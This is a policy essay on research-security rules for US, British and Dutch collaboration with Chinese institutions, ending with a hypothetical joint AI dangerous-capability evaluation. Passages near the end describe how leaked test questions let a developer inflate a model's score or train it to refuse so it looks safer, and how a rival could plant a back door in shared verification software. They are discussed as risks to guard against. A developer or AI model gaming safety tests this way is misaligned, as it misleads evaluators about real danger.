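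The universities' responses are largely missing from the coverage, which is not evidence for or against the findings. The *Epoch Times*, whose article NTD carried, said the organisations it contacted did not respond before publication. Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment and printed no reply.

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm* argues that Chinese laboratories escape due diligence because they benefit as co-authors and rarely receive Western grants directly. That explains many of the joint papers, but not every collaboration. The University of Bath formally named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner in CAMERA 2.0, a programme with $13 million from UKRI. The Human Rights Foundation says the programme focused on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. An ordinary partner check could have raised questions about Zhejiang Lab's work with CETC. For the co-authored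 papers, a university would have had to check SAIRI's director and partners before its researchers began the joint work.

Checking the whole institution would still leave a hard decision. *Eyes Wide Open* (Stoff and Tiffert, 2021) found that some divisions and affiliated companies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a leading centre for AI, advanced medicine and other useful science while also working with police on mass surveillance, particularly in Xinjiang. A university that refused all work with the institute would lose the medical research too. To avoid that, it would have to screen the division it planned to work with, as it would on a civilian campus with a single defence laboratory.

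## Do the rules work, and what do they cost?

Most of the evidence on whether research-security rules work comes from counts of joint papers. Analysts search a database for papers with American and Chinese authors, identify the Chinese institutions with military ties, and check which papers acknowledge funding from an American agency. Like the 2025 report on Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI, these counts can establish ties but not what the Chinese side gained. They also seldom show whether a particular rule made a difference.

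### Counts of joint papers

In the best-known count, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the House Select Committee on China found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of them involved institutions tied to China's defence industry, although the committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives that figure as about 800. The committee's parallel investigation of the Energy Department, *Containment Breach* (2025), found about 4,350 papers over the same two years, about 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners.

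These totals depend on a broad definition. The House Select Committee on China's *Fox in the Henhouse* counts the armed forces, the security services, weapons companies, defence laboratories and every university that the defence-industry agency SASTIND helps to run. A paper on seawater chemistry written with one of those universities counts the same as a paper on missile guidance written with a military academy. The committee argues that everything the Pentagon funds is potentially dual-use, because the Pentagon funds research to equip future soldiers. That is a fair point about the American side, but it doesn't show that the Chinese co-author had anything to do with weapons.

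Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) used a much narrower test in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, a study for the Center for Research Security and Integrity, an American non-profit. They counted only papers written with laboratories that they judged the Chinese state to have designated as defence laboratories. They began with more than 200 candidate laboratories and searched for papers from January 2019 to July 2025 under every English and Chinese name they could find. They excluded papers with more than 15 authors, because two co-authors on such a paper may never have spoken, and then checked each laboratory's status. This left 1,793 papers with 45 laboratories. Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 joint papers over nearly the same period using a definition closer to the committee's, so the choice of definition changes the total about fifteenfold.

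Of the 1,793 papers, 313 credited American federal funding. Stoff and colleagues found that the grants were worth $943.5 million, nearly 72% of it from the National Science Foundation. They call this an underestimate, because some papers name no grant and the value of some grants isn't public. But the total is probably far higher than what the joint work cost. It includes the full value of each grant, about $3 million per paper, and a large grant can pay for dozens of papers of which only one has a Chinese co-author.

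The ties were also concentrated, with four of the 45 laboratories accounting for nearly 37% of the papers. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, produced 88 papers, more than any other American institution. Most of them came from a collaboration, apparently begun before 2010, between one senior professor and a group at Central South University. Ending a few long relationships like this one could reduce the number of papers more than requiring every scientist in the country to fill out a new form.

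Stoff and colleagues conclude that American institutions either failed to make basic checks or ignored the risks. That conclusion is persuasive for the welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology, which China's main missile builder helps to run. It is less persuasive for the powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University, which has the most joint papers, 285. They acknowledge that no current authoritative source explicitly calls it a national defence laboratory, and they include it because of the work it does. Only two of the 45 laboratories use the word "defence" in any English version of their names.

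Neither count can test the rules now in force, because the Pentagon's funding ban began with the 2026 financial year, after both periods had ended. The counts test even the older rules only partially. A paper published in August 2023 may describe experiments from 2021 under a grant awarded in 2019, before the presidential memorandum on research security and well before the Pentagon's risk matrix. An author's affiliation can also change between the experiment and the publication.

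Papers written with the defence laboratories fell only modestly in 2024, and 2025 was on course to match that year's total. Stoff and colleagues had expected a bigger drop after several years of warnings and compulsory training. Publication delays explain some of this but probably not all, since the warnings began around 2019. This suggests that disclosure and training alone did not end work with some of China's most clearly military laboratories. The two reports are not fully independent, because one of the study's three authors is also a lead investigator for the House committee.

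The committee also looked at human rights, which most studies of research security leave out. It found several Pentagon-funded projects with organizations that had well-documented roles in abuses or mass surveillance, but no clear Pentagon policy on such partners. It reported that the Pentagon did not monitor grants after awarding them, even where it had imposed conditions. If a researcher promised to keep a partner away from unpublished data, the Pentagon would therefore not check whether they had done so.

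### The Pentagon's audits

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships or risk losing federal research money. They had to review all identified foreign collaborations, assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, and end problematic partnerships. They had two weeks, until 31 August, to submit their reports. An unnamed official said that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30 (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*).

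On 19 October, the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with bodies on the Section 1286 list, and that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), a news article based on the announcement, explains that these included precautionary terminations involving bodies not on the list. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release issued the same day by the House Select Committee on China, described these actions as the end of "more than 80 collaborations" with Chinese entities of concern. The Pentagon's phrase is looser and could cover the closure of a joint laboratory, the lapse of an unused exchange agreement or one of several steps towards ending a single partnership. The Pentagon gave no breakdown.

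Even if every action ended a separate tie, the average would be fewer than three per university. That fits the account of Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, who told Hollingsworth that most of the council's members had moved away from listed institutions in the years after the first list. She objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence and worried that universities would be blamed for partnerships formed before the list. But the figure also supports the Pentagon's position, because some ties to listed bodies evidently survived until a threat to funding ended them.

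The result is weak evidence about other universities. Physics World noted that the Pentagon had not explained why it chose these 30, several of which the administration had criticised over unrelated matters. The result is even weaker evidence about surveillance, because the Section 1286 list leaves out the police ministry's universities. An institution could satisfy the audit and keep a partner that builds face-recognition systems for a provincial police force.

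### What an ended tie prevents

Ending a partnership prevents harm only if the partner would have gained something useful that it could not easily get elsewhere. Suppose the audits ended 60 live projects. If a quarter of them would have passed on something of military value, and the partner could have found a substitute in four out of five of those cases, the audits prevented 60 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3 harmful transfers. If half would have passed on something of military value, and the partner could have found a substitute in only one out of five of those cases, the audits prevented 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

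The Pentagon may know more. According to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI*, Under Secretary Emil Michael issued a memo on 9 December 2025 ordering a damage assessment of selected cases from the committee's reports, to start within 45 days. No result appears to be public. The DoD Office of Inspector General has also evaluated how well the department protects academic research, but its *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) contains classified information, so outsiders can see at most a redacted copy.

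Individual cases give some idea of the harm at stake. The House committee obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. It credits the partnership with leading China to new materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". This is much stronger evidence than a shared byline, because the Chinese side describes what it gained. But institutions tend to exaggerate the value of their own projects, and the document doesn't distinguish between what China learned through the professor's help and what it could have read in journals.

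The committee's other main example is Duke University, where a laboratory with Air Force money built a prototype microwave "invisibility cloak" in 2006. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student, encouraged a collaboration with a laboratory in China, and Duke's academics approved it. He allegedly passed on proprietary research. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of related materials for stealth. If the allegation is true, the loss was serious, but much of it went through a student already inside the laboratory, whom a ban on listed partners might not have stopped. The committee points out that the Pentagon's reviews ignored foreign students unless they were key personnel.

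Other losses involve no partnership. In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of hacking universities and researchers, according to Legis1. Rules about co-authors would not have prevented the alleged hacking, though better network security might have.

Most of the European evidence concerns advisory services. The UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) describes the "initial impact" of RCAT in the four years since its advisory service opened, but the paper is the government's account of its own service. The outside evaluation of the Dutch advice desk credited it with raising awareness, which is useful but different from preventing harmful transfers.

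### Collaboration lost

The rules may also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. *Building resilience in international research collaboration*, a UKRI-funded project at the University of Manchester's Manchester Institute of Innovation Research, studied how British academics see and respond to research-security risks. According to Times Higher Education, the project's September 2026 report says that heightened security measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration. Academics have an interest in fewer checks, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat, but only they know which projects they decided not to start. A study of perceptions can establish that the effect exists, but measuring its size requires data on what people did.

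The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that joint papers by American and Chinese authors have fallen by some 20% in recent years, especially in the most sensitive engineering fields. The institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, presents the fall as a loss. A supporter of the rules could see the same pattern as success, since the rules were supposed to have the most effect in sensitive engineering.

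American policy is unlikely to be the only cause of the fall in American papers with China. The pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries for nearly three years. The Quincy Institute also says that China's political controls, ideological oversight and strict data regulations make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to working there. A study could separate these causes by comparing American papers with China to German or Japanese ones over the same years. Chinese data rules and travel bans affected all three countries, so a larger fall in the American papers would point towards American policy.

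If joint papers overall fell by about a fifth while papers with defence laboratories fell only modestly, suspicion may have deterred chemists and ecologists about as much as people working with weapons laboratories. One would expect this from a policy that made every Chinese tie feel risky without clearly forbidding the worst ones. But the two figures cover different years and use different methods, so this is only a possibility.

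The scientific value of the lost papers is harder to judge. Shih and Wagner (2024), in *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, report that American–Chinese papers receive more citations than papers by either country's researchers working alone. That suggests the collaborations produced good work, but it doesn't show that collaborating improved the work. Strong scientists find foreign partners more easily, and a joint paper is likely to be read in both countries. The wider readership could raise citations considerably, since roughly 57% of citations to Chinese papers come from within China.

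### Scientists of Chinese descent

Research security efforts in the United States have harmed some scientists because of their background. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed ties to China. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

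*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, taken around the time the programme ended. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. A scholars' advocacy group ran the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Even much lower figures would matter to a country that depends on these scientists. The survey measured fear under a criminal enforcement campaign that has since ended, so it can't show how people feel about the funding bans of 2026.

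A 2024 study by Ruixue Jia and colleagues measured the output of more than 113,000 American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with other foreigners, mainly in the impact of their papers and less in the number. This is better evidence than the survey because both groups faced the ordinary difficulties of international work. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also links tensions with China to slower American progress in some scientific fields.

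In its 2025 report, the House committee responds to the charge of discrimination by citing Chinese government directives that urge scientists of Chinese origin abroad to hold part-time posts in China, file patents there and use foreign laboratories for China's benefit. It concludes that the United States targets "malign activities" and not people for who they are. The directives are evidence that China recruits along ethnic lines, and they explain why investigators might look at such ties, but they do not show that investigators treated similar conduct alike. A white professor who forgets to report a visiting post in Wuhan should face the same response as a Chinese-American colleague who makes the same mistake. In January 2026, after eight years of enforcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had still not assessed whether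 they could apply their safeguards without discrimination, according to Legis1.

### Paperwork

Universities often complain about the administrative burden but seldom quantify it. AAU and APLU (2025), which represent leading research universities and public universities, wrote to Congress opposing Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act. They objected that it would require universities to collect data on conferences, personal travel and gifts of any value, and that its five-year review of past ties would be "virtually impossible to implement". They added that the science agencies were losing the staff who would have to run the system. Congress dropped the bill, so universities never faced this burden.

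COGR, a university association, estimated in 2022 that the disclosure rules would cost more than $50 million nationwide in the first year. That is a lot of staff time, but only about 0.1 per cent of annual federal spending on university research. Universities may lose more through caution. Because a false certification can lead to a claim for triple damages, a university's lawyers will prefer to refuse a doubtful project even if checking it would take only an afternoon.

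### The arguments

On 13 October 2026 the House Select Committee on China published a reply to its critics, described in its *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The committee rejected four objections to tighter rules, namely that they would damage academic freedom, that they would hold back innovation, that they would create too much paperwork, and that they are unnecessary because universities can police themselves.

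The committee's last objection is its strongest. It released more than 700 pages of investigation files from the National Science Foundation's inspector general with its reply, documenting hidden Chinese appointments, undisclosed pay and repeated failures to report them. AAU and APLU had told Congress that existing prohibitions, training and reviews "are working", but their evidence was mainly a list of procedures universities and agencies had adopted. The files show that some scientists evaded those procedures for years, but not how common this was, because an inspector general investigates suspects, not a random sample of grant holders.

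The files are also weaker evidence than the committee suggests for its preferred remedy, the list-based ban in the SIRA Act. They describe people who broke existing rules. A scientist willing to hide a salary from a Chinese university would probably hide a banned co-author too, at least until the paper came out. The files more directly support closer monitoring after an award, which the committee also recommends.

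On innovation, AAU and APLU argue that joint work reveals where Chinese science is ahead, so ending it would put "a blindfold on the United States". They quote the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit achieved by placing controls on fundamental research". The committee counters that the openness is one-sided, because China restricts foreign access to its largest academic database and often limits the sharing of data and methods. Both can be right, depending on the project. An American who spends a month in a leading Chinese battery laboratory learns things that no journal would publish, while one who sends data and gets back a finished paper may learn very little. Asking each applicant what the American side expects to learn would tell an agency more than either general claim.

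Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, complain that officials treat co-authorship "as equivalent to capability transfer". Their opponents, Stoff and colleagues, agree that publication data is a crude measure that gives little insight into what the partners did together. The two sides disagree about what to assume when nobody knows what they did. Stoff and colleagues think Americans must assume that a defence laboratory will look for military uses in everything it does, even environmental science. In one of their examples, the Chinese collaborators on car radar research with American civilian funding were also pursuing ways to jam radar by deception. The assumption seems right for a designated defence laboratory, but applying it to a large university that happens to have a defence agreement would condemn a great deal of harmless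 work.

Wagner and Simon's alternative, "smart openness", would sort research fields into three groups according to what kind of harm might follow, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Fields with low risk on all three, such as seismology and pure mathematics, would be green and fully open. A field would be yellow if at least one of the three is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. Scientists would help to draw up the groups and would register their yellow projects.

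This would assure researchers that some work is safe, which current policy does not do. But the yellow group, which they consider their main innovation, is poorly defined. They leave yellow projects to university security officers and government agencies in one place, but restrict them to allies such as Britain and Australia in another. That restriction would exclude China, although they also want Americans to seek out Chinese partners in fields where China leads. Their red group largely follows existing government technology lists, which include all of artificial intelligence, biotechnology and clean energy. The scheme also pays too little attention to the partner, since a nuclear weapons institute would be a poor place to study earthquakes even if the field were rated green.

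Chinese state media make a different prediction. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) warns that the planned ban would make universities wary even of projects the foundation doesn't fund and of partners that aren't on any list. A government newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026) similarly relays American scientists' fears that suit Beijing. Still, the precautionary terminations in the Pentagon's audits give the prediction some support, unless the universities had good private reasons to distrust those partners. The newspaper also claims that decoupling will fail to slow China's technological progress, but that concerns a much broader policy than research funding, and joint-paper data can't settle it.

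The disagreement has not narrowed much. In *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, a debate published by the think tank Brookings in November 2026, experts differed over whether to be more open or more closed. Biggs (2026), in *Moving Past a Binary Framework*, partly blames the way people pose the problem and argues that the popular formula "as open as possible and as closed as necessary" has had unintended consequences. He has a point, since a university that has checked a partner carefully can often share more with it than one that has not.

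### What data could settle

Several of these disputes continue mainly because nobody has collected the right figures, or because the government has not published them.

| Disputed claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's ban reduces ties to listed bodies | Joint papers before and after the ban, sorted by the date of the grant and not of publication |
| Ended ties deprived the Chinese military of something | The Pentagon's damage assessments, with the number of cases that showed no damage |
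| The rules put off harmless work | Trends in joint papers on unrestricted subjects with unlisted partners, compared with other countries' trends |
| Enforcement is discriminatory | How agencies treated similar disclosure errors by scientists of different backgrounds |
| The paperwork is excessive | Staff hours per project, and the number of real problems the checks found |

The first of these should be possible within two or three years, as papers from grants made under the ban begin to appear. Analysts will have to watch for changed names, because China is merging its civilian and defence laboratories into a single national system, and the official label that the narrow count depends on may disappear. A fall in listed affiliations could then mean either that the ties had ended or that they had become harder to see.

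Even perfect figures would not settle the whole argument. Suppose everyone agreed that a ban stops one transfer of real military value for every forty harmless projects it ends. Moolenaar might accept that trade-off because a weapon could kill people in a war over Taiwan. A cancer researcher might reject it because some of the forty projects could have saved lives too. People also disagree about who should have the burden of proof. The committee wants scientists to stay away from a listed partner unless they can justify an exception, whereas AAU and APLU want the government to show why a particular project is dangerous.

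Some objections don't depend on consequences. A taxpayer may not want to pay for work with a military laboratory even if the laboratory learns nothing from it, just as a university may refuse to be associated with the Xinjiang police. A scientist may believe that the state has no right to choose co-authors for open research, whatever the effect on national security. Evidence can help them see what they would give up by following their principles, but Congress, funders and universities still have to decide whose principles to follow.

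## How do the rules apply to a joint AI safety project?

No research-security rule in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands or the EU appears to treat AI safety differently from other AI research. The Department of War's ban on funding work with listed institutions has no exceptions by subject, and NSF proposed none in its July 2026 letter. ATAS, the British scheme for vetting foreign researchers, covers artificial intelligence as a whole. The draft Dutch screening law would cover most of the field, whether the research aimed to make a model more capable or harder to misuse. Safety projects can use the general exceptions for fundamental or basic research, as can projects on other subjects.

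A focus on AI safety can even make a project harder to approve. A test of whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent may contain information about nerve agents, and governments control that information much more strictly than ordinary machine learning.

Many scientists already face these questions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and has stayed ahead since. Most American safety papers still had no foreign author.

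### Which Chinese AI safety groups are on a list?

The Pentagon's latest Section 1286 list affects several leading Chinese groups. The University of Illinois told its researchers that the list was updated on 23 July 2026. The update added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities, according to the research firm Kharon. DXY 丁香园 found no entry for Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong because it was writing on 14 July, before the update.

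The Entity List matters more for two other groups. The Commerce Department added the AI company Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, in March. It linked both to China's military modernisation.

| Body | Section 1286 list, July 2026 | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Only its Center for International Security and Strategy | No university-level entry in mid-July 2026 |
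| Peking University | No | No university-level entry in mid-July 2026 |
| Fudan University | Yes | No university-level entry in mid-July 2026 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Yes | No university-level entry in mid-July 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Unconfirmed |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | No | Added March 2025 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Unclear | Unconfirmed |
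| Zhipu | No | Added January 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No | Depends on the member |

If a body's status is marked "unconfirmed" in the table, a university should search the current Entity List for its Chinese and English names before relying on that status. For companies, the university should also search the Section 1260H list, which includes Alibaba and Baidu, according to the Federal Register. Both are large developers of AI models.

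It is unclear whether the Pentagon's list covers the Institute of Automation in Beijing. The list includes the "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates", followed by ten names. The Beijing institute is not among them, but the Shenyang Institute of Automation is, and a screener could easily confuse the two. The word "select" suggests that the academy's other institutes fall outside the ban. But the University of Illinois describes the academy itself as newly listed, and many of the Beijing institute's scientists also teach at the academy's university. A team with Pentagon funding should get a written answer from its programme officer before working with anyone at the institute.

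Tsinghua's entry is narrow, but it covers a centre that has held unofficial talks on AI and security with American experts. The Pentagon's ban would not normally apply to a project with a computer scientist elsewhere at Tsinghua, but it could if the centre organised the project's workshops or paid for its travel.

China presented the AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations with no large laboratory of its own, so a foreign university has to screen whichever members would do the work. Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the think tank CAICT have taken part. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and the Pentagon cited ties to that ministry among its reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu.

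The Pentagon lists only part of Tsinghua, but ASPI's tracker put the university in its highest risk category in 2019, so due diligence should go beyond the Pentagon's list. The lists may also grow during a project. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department undersecretary, told Kharon that governments tend to use such a new power on easy targets first and then widen its use. The Pentagon began adding Chinese civilian universities only in 2025. A three-year agreement with Tsinghua should therefore specify what happens to the data, the code and the students if the Pentagon lists the whole university in the second year.

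### A shared test for dangerous abilities

The following project is invented. A university team and a group in Tsinghua's computer science department want to find out whether AI models would help a user make a chemical weapon or break into a water company's network. Their test has four parts:

- software that puts questions to a model and scores the answers
- 400 harmless practice questions about ordinary chemistry and computing
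- 200 hazardous questions with answers written by experts
- methods for drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, known as elicitation.

In the starting version, a private foundation funds the project. The two sides jointly write and publish the software and practice questions. Each side writes its own hazardous questions, keeps them in its own country, and tests its own country's models on its own computers. The two sides exchange only the scores from these tests, and nobody travels.

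This version can probably go ahead in all three countries. The British university would follow its own policy and the Trusted Research guidance, and would be wise to ask RCAT about the partner because of the subject. The American university would not need an export licence for the published software, and the project would not breach any federal funding conditions. The Dutch university would assess the project against the national risk indicators and then decide for itself. Under those indicators, a Chinese partner and a sensitive subject are both reasons to look more closely.

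The table shows what happens when one fact changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Britain | United States | Netherlands and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public funder pays | UKRI requires due diligence | NSF or Pentagon money is still possible | A Horizon Europe call may exclude Chinese partners |
| The partner is at Shanghai Jiao Tong | No ban, but military ties need closer checks | Pentagon money is barred, and NSF plans a similar ban | No ban, but military ties count against the project |
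| The partner is BAAI | American rules may apply to American equipment | Controlled items need a licence, and NSF plans a ban | American rules may apply to American equipment |
| The hazardous questions go to the partner in private | May need a licence | May need a licence | May need a licence |
| The partner gets the scoring software before publication | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
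| A Chinese doctoral student joins the team for a year | Needs an ATAS certificate | Access to controlled information may need a licence | The university screens the student |

#### The funder and the partner

Changing the funder makes little difference to a project with Tsinghua but a large difference to one with Shanghai Jiao Tong. An American team with foundation funding could write an open paper with a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor, but a team with Pentagon funding could not.

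NSF's ban for the teams it funds was still only a proposal on 4 December 2026, when research organisations were warning that it could discourage useful collaborations (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*). If the proposal takes effect, both Shanghai Jiao Tong and BAAI will be off limits to NSF grants, because NSF would use the Entity List as well as the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon's present ban doesn't cover BAAI.

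The White House budget office's proposal would put even Tsinghua off limits, but NSF has decided not to follow it for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

A team that expects trouble could coordinate with its partner instead of collaborating. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as pursuing a common goal separately and in parallel, and collaboration as pursuing it jointly. The American team could publish its scoring software, and a Shanghai Jiao Tong group could download it, run its own tests and publish the results. NSF would have little basis for calling that joint research. If the Americans sent early versions of the software to Shanghai and discussed the results before publication, RPI would tell its staff to treat that as collaboration. The University of Kentucky also thinks NSF is reading "collaboration" broadly. If the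 teams work separately, neither can check how the other ran the test, and being able to check was one of the main reasons to design it together.

The British and Dutch universities would have to judge for themselves whether Shanghai Jiao Tong's defence work matters for this project. Kharon describes hypersonic-weapons research at a national laboratory in the university's materials science school and says that at least five of the university's schools hold licences for military-quality research or products. A group that tests language models may have no connection to those schools. However, a cyber test could interest the military whoever writes it, so the British and Dutch universities have reason to limit their work with Shanghai Jiao Tong to public material.

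The partner's source of funding can matter more than any of this. If the Tsinghua group acknowledged a grant from CGTRI, the institute in MI5's alert, a British team would have to stop, even if the practice questions were harmless.

#### Open or private results

Researchers can usually avoid export controls by publishing their work, but publishing all of a test for dangerous AI abilities could do harm. Expert answers on how to make a nerve agent, for example, would partly serve as instructions for making one. Publishing them would make them available to terrorists, who are no safer as recipients than a Chinese laboratory.

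Publishing test questions also makes the test less reliable. Suppose a model can answer 60 of the 200 hazardous questions, or 30%. If 80 questions leak and the developer trains the model on their answers, it will score about 58%, because it will get those 80 right plus 30% of the other 120. If the developer trains it to refuse the 80 leaked questions, it will score about 18% and look safer than it is. Bucknall and colleagues mention the first problem, overlap between training and test data, as something rivals could usefully study together.

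Once the team intends to keep the questions private, the American exemption no longer covers them, and the British exemption for basic research was never likely to cover a practical test. The team may therefore need a licence, depending on the content. Questions on how to phrase a convincing scam email would rarely require one, but detailed answers on producing a listed chemical might well.

The best arrangement is therefore the original one, in which the software and practice questions are public and the hazardous questions stay with their owner. The partners can still test each other's public models without exchanging questions, because the owner can run the questions through the other side's model and report the scores. For unreleased models, Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private.

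British ministers could also examine the contract under the National Security and Investment Act if it gave the Tsinghua group exclusive rights to the test. They would have little reason to do so if the test were openly licensed.

#### Data, code, staff and computing power

Elicitation methods deserve more caution than the rest of the code. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of some models' standing instructions. Similarly, if the team found a better way to draw out a model's hacking ability, a developer could build it into a product. The team could agree to use only published elicitation methods. The test would then understate what the models can do, and the team should say so when it publishes the results.

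A visiting student brings a different risk, because a person inside the laboratory can see more than the project's files. ATAS would examine the student's planned research before arrival, but the hazardous questions would be on a computer nearby. The team should keep them on a machine that neither the student nor any colleague who doesn't need them can use. This is fairer and safer than restricting only the student.

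Sharing computers has been harder since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Running 600 questions through a model takes little computing power, and Tsinghua is not a company in the ordinary sense. A project that gave Zhipu months of access to a large cluster would be far more likely to need a licence. A European university should also check whether it needs one, because American controls can apply to American chips abroad.

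#### The human-rights check

A human-rights assessment of the project starts with the people it could harm. The victims of a chemical attack could be anywhere, but that danger comes mainly from the hazardous questions, and the security measures already address it. The assessment also covers three other groups.

If the team takes its practice questions from real chatbot conversations, the people who wrote them could be identifiable. Some Chinese users may have asked about protests or religion. The team can avoid this risk by writing its own questions.

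The test could also affect Chinese users if "dangerous" comes to include political speech. The Tsinghua group might suggest a section on "social stability" because Chinese models have to pass such tests. Before they start, the partners should agree on a written list of subjects limited to physical harm and computer crime. The foreign team should leave the project if the Tsinghua group insists on political questions.

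Finally, the Chinese researchers could suffer because of their results. If the test showed that a leading Chinese model gave good advice on making weapons, Chinese officials might object to the paper. The partners should agree in advance who can delay publication, and the Chinese authors should be able to take their names off the paper.

A partner for this test can do well on the security check and badly on the human-rights check, or the reverse. Shanghai Jiao Tong is on the Pentagon's list, but nothing in Kharon's account concerns the police. The Institute of Automation isn't on the list, but Stoff and Tiffert found that some of its divisions worked with police on mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Under the Flemish universities' recommendations, that record could rule the institute out whatever the project was about. Under the UN principles, the decision would depend on whether harm was linked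 to this test, so a group in another division that only scored answers about chemistry would probably pass.

Xiao'ou Tang, a former director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was the founder of SenseTime. That gives a screener reason to ask whether the laboratory and SenseTime have joint staff or contracts, but it isn't evidence that the laboratory's safety researchers work on surveillance.

### What Chinese law requires of the partner

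The Chinese team must also follow China's rules on sending data abroad. Under rules issued in March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave the country without a security review if they contain no personal information or "important data". Important data are those whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. The scores and practice questions would normally qualify for this exemption.

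A joint project probably could not freely send real user conversations out of China. China's Personal Information Protection Law usually requires an official security assessment, a certification or a standard contract before personal data go abroad. The 2024 rules waive this requirement for ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people a year, but not for sensitive data, such as religious beliefs or medical records. The law also normally requires people's consent. It protects Chinese citizens from some careless sharing by researchers, but not from their own police.

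Under State Council rules from 2018, Chinese scientists who have to submit data from publicly funded work to a foreign journal must first give the data to their own institution. A foreign partner should therefore assume that anything it adds to a shared dataset will end up in the Chinese university's central records.

Chinese export controls cover technology as well as goods. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that require permission to transfer abroad, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including speech synthesis and some personalised recommendation systems. Software that scores written answers is unlikely to be in the catalogue. If the partners also tested whether a model can imitate a person's voice, the Chinese side might need a licence to share its speech software.

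Cyber tests have a more serious problem. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden people to give details of an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation except the maker of the product. The maker has to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days. If a model found a new flaw in a Chinese router during the test, the Tsinghua group could not give its foreign colleagues the details. If the foreign team found a flaw in a Western product and told Tsinghua, it might give the Chinese state a usable weapon. The sensible answer is to test models only on flaws that the makers have already fixed.

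A Chinese university may also be unable to accept some terms that an American university wants. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations from helping to carry out foreign restrictions that China considers discriminatory. A clause requiring Tsinghua to keep Shanghai Jiao Tong staff off the project could conflict with this law. The American team could instead name the participants and require its own consent for any addition, which would have much the same effect without mentioning a list.

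### Which safety topics are easier to share?

The nerve-agent questions are among the most sensitive material in AI safety, and much other work is easier to do jointly. Bucknall and colleagues sort topics by four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

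They apply these to four areas and judge that verification and shared protocols are easier than infrastructure and evaluations. They add that this is no reason to avoid the harder two.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It usually doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model. The main risk is that inspectors might see other things along the way, such as a data centre's security systems. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution. They also suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, because a rival could build in a weakness that let it cheat later.

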